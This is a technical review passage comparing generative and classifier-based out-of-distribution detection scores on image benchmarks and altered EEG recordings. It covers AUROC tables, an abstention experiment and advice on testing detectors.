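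Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same problem by using OOD images to fit linear detectors to classifier features. On ImageNet-1K, the average AUROC was 0.989 on new images from an OOD dataset used in the fitting, but 0.917 when the whole dataset was left out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A Mahalanobis-type score, which has no constants to tune and uses no OOD images, reached 0.891 on ImageNet-1K and 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 it detected unfamiliar datasets better than the fitted detector did.

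Logit scores can fail on both ID and OOD images. Some ID images are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used only these as ID data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6. Classifiers are also often confident about OOD images. A small network, trained to distinguish cars from trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

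Li and colleagues also report FPR@95, the share of OOD images that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. A random score would miss 95% of OOD images. The MSP missed 66.5% on average across three OOD datasets and 14 models trained or fine-tuned on photographs.

Some common remedies don't directly measure whether an input is OOD. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about the classifier's weights, which shrinks as ID data accumulate, whether or not OOD inputs exist. In one experiment, more ID data made such a detector worse. Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble later OOD inputs. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" class, detected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

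### The same objection against generative models

Li and colleagues do not recommend generative models instead. They argue that detection depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and that a generative model provides only the denominator.

In a simple example, the ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. The best possible ranking scores larger values as more likely to be OOD and gives 0.921. A model whose mean is far below 0 produces this better ranking, even though it fits the ID data very poorly.

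With learned features, too, a worse fit can accompany better detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to ID data got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. In contrast, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models on transformer features detected OOD data better when they fit the data better. The relation evidently depends on the model and the OOD data, so held-out likelihood alone is not a reliable way to choose a detector.

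The level of detail a model captures also affects how well its scores detect OOD data. Suppose the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so dogs look far more anomalous than cats. For detecting other species, a coarser model that distinguishes only "dog" from "cat" would work better.

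Their tests of modern generative models used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, as the score. The model was trained on ImageNet-1K. The score failed badly on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions, but did reasonably well on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. The experiments did not include DoSE, and SITN did not yet exist, so the results are more direct evidence against likelihood-like scores than against generative models in general.

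### The best reply from the classifier side

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because every detector trained only on ID data needs a substitute for the unknown ratio. The practical test is how well that substitute works. Classifier features are also one way to meet Li's own demand for a coarser description, since a good classifier discards the brightness and texture of a dog's coat but keeps the features that identify it as a dog.

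Larger models and more varied training data make classifier scores better at detecting OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) missed 83.2% of OOD images with a ResNet-18, 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with a very large transformer pretrained on internet images. Using the transformer's largest logit instead of the MSP lowered its miss rate to 44.8%. Across 54 models, the AUROC of the MSP generally rose with ImageNet accuracy.

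Li and colleagues accept that pretraining helps, but two of their findings limit the reply. Some of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so the test images were not entirely new to them. Even with the very large transformer's features, a linear classifier trained directly on ID and OOD examples had an AUROC more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

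### Altered brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, discussed earlier for its filters and resampling, compares generative and classifier scores most directly. Bomatter and Gouk trained a flow-matching model without labels. They also trained a temporal convolutional network, a classifier that applies filters along the time axis, on the same recordings. The classifier was trained to tell normal from abnormal recordings on TUAB, and to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia on CAUEEG.

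Every test segment was altered and paired with its clean original, which served as the in-distribution (ID) example. Both groups therefore contain the same patients with the same diagnoses, so only the alteration can separate them. The table gives the AUROCs on TUAB.

| Alteration | MSP | Energy | ASH | Mahalanobis | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 125 Hz | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.548 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
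| Resampling, 150 Hz | 0.457 | 0.479 | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.646 | 0.647 | 0.981 |
| Resampling, 200 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.522 | 0.654 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| Half the channels shuffled | 0.553 | 0.431 | 0.494 | 0.741 | 0.682 | 0.711 | 0.924 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.460 | 0.775 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
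| Reference at Cz | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.597 | 0.851 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Reference at T7 and T8 | 0.587 | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.794 | 0.896 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.719 | 0.786 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| High-pass, 2 Hz | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.506 | 0.348 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| High-pass, 4 Hz | 0.531 | 0.603 | 0.550 | 0.321 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.749 |
| High-pass, 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.637 | 0.285 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
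| Low-pass, 45 Hz | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Low-pass, 30 Hz | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.986 |
| Low-pass, 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.541 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

SITN has the best result in every row. The contrast between the families is sharpest for the 15 Hz low-pass filter, which removes most of the frequency range but barely changes any classifier score. ODIN never differs from the MSP by more than 0.007, as expected from the two-class argument, because only ODIN's small input shift can change the ranking.

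The advantage does not extend to every generative score, however. Typicality and DoSE stay near chance on all three high-pass filters, on the mildest low-pass filter and on two swapped channels. For typicality, a short calculation explains why. If the log-likelihoods of clean and altered segments are normally distributed with the same spread, and the plain likelihood has an AUROC of a, then typicality has an AUROC of

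a² + (1 − a)² = ½ + 2(a − ½)².

The two-sided test corrects a reversed ranking, but it also squares the AUROC's distance from chance. For the 45 Hz filter, this should turn a likelihood AUROC of 0.461 into 0.503, and the measured value is 0.507. For the 15 Hz filter, it should turn 0.016 into 0.969, and the measured value is 0.975. In Li's example with two Gaussians, the same formula turns 0.921 into 0.855.

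The Mahalanobis score behaves differently from the other classifier scores. It beats both typicality and DoSE on shuffled channels and detects a changed reference fairly well. But on high-pass filtering it tends to rate filtered segments as more normal than clean ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.285 on TUAB and 0.153 on CAUEEG. This may be because slow, large waves spread the features of clean segments widely, so removing the waves moves the features closer to the class averages. The energy score moves in the right direction on the same filters, possibly because weaker activity also shrinks the logits.

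On CAUEEG, SITN leads on only eight of the fifteen alterations. DoSE leads on six: the three changes of reference, the two stronger channel shuffles and the 15 Hz low-pass filter. Most of these leads are tiny, such as 1.000 against 0.997 for a changed reference, but DoSE reaches 0.982 against 0.968 when all channels are shuffled. DoSE also improves on typicality far more on CAUEEG than on TUAB. For resampling at 125 Hz, for example, DoSE scores 0.760 and typicality 0.587.

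On the remaining CAUEEG alteration, a 2 Hz high-pass filter, the energy score from the classifier does best, with an AUROC of 0.640 compared with 0.606 for SITN. The classifier scores do worst when the CAUEEG reference is changed to Cz, where energy has an AUROC of 0.230 and the MSP 0.281. Both are below 0.5 because the classifier is usually more confident on the wrongly referenced recordings than on the correct ones.

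### Refusing to predict

Detecting an altered input is useful mainly if it prevents a wrong diagnosis. Bomatter and Gouk therefore let the TUAB classifier abstain, and tested two rules for when it should. One rejects a segment if its SITN score exceeds a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The other uses ID validation data to convert the MSP into an estimated probability of being correct, and rejects a segment if that probability is below 60%. They tested both rules on clean segments alone and on a mixture of clean segments and copies resampled to 200 Hz. Coverage is the share of segments that receive a prediction. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the number of wrong predictions per 100 segments in the mixture, with rejected segments included in the 100.

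| Rule | Coverage, clean | Accuracy, clean | Coverage, mixture | Accuracy, mixture | Errors per 100, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 32.5 |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% | 27.4 |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% | 9.6 |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% | 6.9 |

Half of the mixture is OOD, so the results for the resampled copies and the clean segments can be calculated separately. Accuracy on the resampled copies must be about 54.5%, little better than random guessing. SITN accepts only about 0.5% of these copies, so its coverage of 49.5% is almost entirely clean segments. The MSP accepts about 90% of the resampled copies and 88% of the clean segments, so it rejects a slightly larger share of the data the classifier can handle.

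On clean data, however, the MSP predicts the classifier's errors better than SITN does. Accuracy rises with the MSP, except at the highest values, where it drops. SITN does little to predict which clean segments the classifier will get wrong, apart from the most extreme 1%, because a typical recording can still be a borderline case for the classifier.

How much each rule helps therefore depends on how often OOD inputs arrive. If only one segment in a hundred were resampled and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the MSP rule would prevent about five errors per 100 segments and SITN about one. However, the MSP rule would reject twelve segments, compared with two or three for SITN. The large benefit of SITN in the table comes from a mixture in which half the inputs are OOD.

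Some OOD inputs also do little harm. Bomatter and Gouk report that low-pass filtering affected the dementia classifier less than other alterations did. If a classifier score fails to flag such an input, the covariate shift goes undetected, but the diagnosis may still be correct.

### New classes that resemble old ones

Image benchmarks mostly test the opposite situation, in which the recording is ordinary and the content is new. The standard benchmark is OpenOOD, which fixes the datasets and supplies trained classifiers. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs from 200 classes. For ImageNet, they are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain photographs from classes outside ImageNet.

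Järve and colleagues list the AUROCs of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 classifiers on each OOD dataset. The next table compares four of these AUROCs with the results given earlier for scores computed from pixels, all with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. TempScale is the MSP with a temperature fitted to ID data, and ViM combines features with logits.

| Score | Computed from | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempScale | Classifier logits | 0.872 | 0.917 |
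| ASH | Classifier activations | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| k-NN | Classifier features | 0.897 | 0.927 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| DoSE with Glow, 2020 | Pixels | 0.569 | 0.973 |
| Multiscale gradient lengths | Pixels | 0.615 | 0.957 |

The generative scores match or beat the classifier scores on house numbers, but they trail k-NN by about 30 points on CIFAR-100, where only the subjects of the images are new. The ID data are the same in both columns, so the change in ranking comes from the kind of shift. Classifier scores also vary widely, and one of them, ASH, does poorly on both datasets.

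On larger photographs, classifier scores still miss many OOD images. *RankOOD* (2025) collects OpenOOD results in which the MSP, when it accepts 95% of ID images, misses 66.0% of images in the near-OOD set SSB-hard and 43.7% in the near-OOD set NINCO. It misses 26.5% in the far-OOD set iNaturalist. The original Mahalanobis score misses an average of 79.1% over the two near-OOD sets, compared with 54.8% for the MSP.

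New photographs can also come from a different source than the ID data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, warn that imported OOD images may carry a covariate shift that a detector can exploit. They avoid this by building their test set from mislabelled images in ImageNet's validation data. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Annotators reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes.

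Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 classifier scores on eight supervised models. The best combination, a linear classifier on DINOv3 features with a newer variant of the Mahalanobis score, missed 64.4% of the OOD images. With a ResNet-50, the best score missed 80.2%. Some of this difficulty comes from how ImageNet was built, because human checkers had already judged that these images belonged to an ID class. But a detector cannot use the source of the images to identify them here, so the result is probably a fairer measure of how well classifier scores detect new content.

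Newer Mahalanobis variants, which rescale features to equal length before measuring distances, worked best for six of the eight models, so the original version's poor results on OpenOOD are weak evidence against feature distances in general.

A generative model can still work when it is fit to features. As described earlier, diffusion likelihoods on transformer features slightly outperformed k-NN on ImageNet-1K. Density and noise tests fail on new classes when they are applied to pixels, where the subject of a photograph accounts for very little of the score.

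### The same network, trained for both tasks

An older experiment suggests why the two families have such different weaknesses. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues trained invertible networks on ImageNet to both classify images and compute their likelihoods. The latent noise follows a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and a weight β sets how strongly training favours classification over density estimation. They then ran a typicality test on images with 15 kinds of corruption. The table shows classification accuracy on clean images and some of the AUROCs.

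| β | Accuracy | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 0.736 | 0.948 | 0.878 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 0.659 | 0.893 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 0.558 | 0.816 | 0.398 | 0.439 |
| Classification only | 76.3% | 0.442 | 0.395 | 0.428 | 0.409 |

Detection gets worse as accuracy rises, even with the same architecture and test. This fits Li and colleagues' point that ordinary classifiers are meant to give the same predictions when an image is shifted, blurred or lit differently, so those predictions are poor at detecting such changes.

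The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, though, because a larger β also makes the likelihood much less accurate, and training on classification alone doesn't fit it at all. Mackowiak and colleagues also didn't run a classifier score on the corrupted images, so we can't tell from the table which kind of score would have done better. Detection of snow and brightness, both visible corruptions, remained below chance at every setting, including for the purely generative network.

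### Text and other recordings

Direct comparisons of generative and classifier scores on text, audio and medical scans are hard to find. For text, Li and colleagues tested only classifier scores, using BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from several genres, and the OOD pairs from image captions or questions about Wikipedia articles. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pairs, four logit scores missed 95% to 96% of the caption pairs, about as many as a random score would, and 83% to 88% of the Wikipedia pairs.

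The caption dataset has the same three labels as the training data, so this is mostly a covariate shift. The classifier scores' failure on it agrees with the EEG results and shows that these scores can fail on text. Without a generative score on the same sentences, though, we can't tell whether another method would work better.

To their knowledge, Bomatter and Gouk were the first to benchmark generative scores on time series. They cite a 2026 study by Mulder and colleagues that found several classifier methods largely ineffective on EEG recordings of imagined movements. A benchmark by Gungor and colleagues for general time series covers only classifier methods and also reports rather poor results.

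### How much weight the EEG comparison can bear

All the alterations in the main EEG experiment are synthetic, and several suit SITN. Filtering and upsampling leave part of the frequency range empty, and SITN uses two statistics, one of which tests directly for an uneven spectrum. Bomatter and Gouk also helped to develop SITN, so they have a natural interest in the kind of damage it detects. But typicality and DoSE, which other researchers developed, also beat the logit scores by a wide margin on the strongest low-pass filter.

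A smaller experiment using real differences between people partly addresses the concern about synthetic data. Bomatter and Gouk trained on recordings from one of nine participants who imagined moving their left or right hand. Only SITN clearly separated new recordings of that participant from those of the other eight. The classifier's accuracy dropped considerably on six of those eight, and the MSP gave its third-lowest OOD score to the participant on whom the classifier did worse than chance. But SITN also marked as OOD two people on whom the classifier did better than on the person it had trained on. These results are averages over many segments, so they provide little evidence about detecting a single OOD segment.

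The classifier baselines were also weak. The main comparison had four scores, all based on logits, with Mahalanobis added in an appendix. It omitted k-NN, ViM and the newer Mahalanobis variants that do best on images. The classifier was small, with 64 filters per layer and no pretraining, and it had only two or three classes to learn, which requires far less varied features than learning 1,000. It is unclear whether a large pretrained EEG network would detect a missing frequency band. If it did, the gap could be considerably smaller.

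The flow-matching model also trained for more steps than the classifier (a million compared with 50,000, at the same batch size), although the validation loss of both had stopped improving. To score each segment, the flow needs 100 steps through its network, while most classifier scores need a single pass.

Bomatter and Gouk suggest that classifier scores do so much better on OpenOOD because image benchmarks often allow extra OOD data and mostly test semantic shifts. The second explanation has better support. Järve's comparison left out methods that train on outlier data, and k-NN still reached 0.897 against CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not inflate the results at all. Extra OOD data can inflate results a great deal when a detector fits many parameters to it, but the basic classifier scores don't fit many parameters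 to such data.

### Conditions that favour each family

Generative scores on raw data outperform classifier scores when an input has familiar content but was corrupted during recording or processing, particularly if the classifier's task does not depend on the affected detail. They are also the natural choice when there are no labels, or when one detector has to screen inputs for several classifiers. Among generative scores, SITN has the best record of detecting mild damage to EEG, while typicality and DoSE detect only stronger alterations.

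Classifier scores work better than generative scores when images of a new class come from the same camera and resemble the known classes, if the classifier was trained on many varied classes. They are also better at finding ID cases that the classifier is likely to get wrong. A hospital concerned about both faulty equipment and ambiguous cases has good reason to run an MSP rule alongside a generative one, as the abstention experiment did, even though the system will then answer less often.

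A team can test the scores on its own data before any real OOD input arrives. It can alter held-out ID inputs in ways its equipment might, then check whether accuracy and the MSP both fall. If only accuracy falls, the MSP will not reveal the problem. To test detection of new classes, the team can leave one ID class out of training and see which score detects it. It should repeat this with several classes, since Lee and Kang's results show that a detector can easily learn one kind of outlier and miss another.
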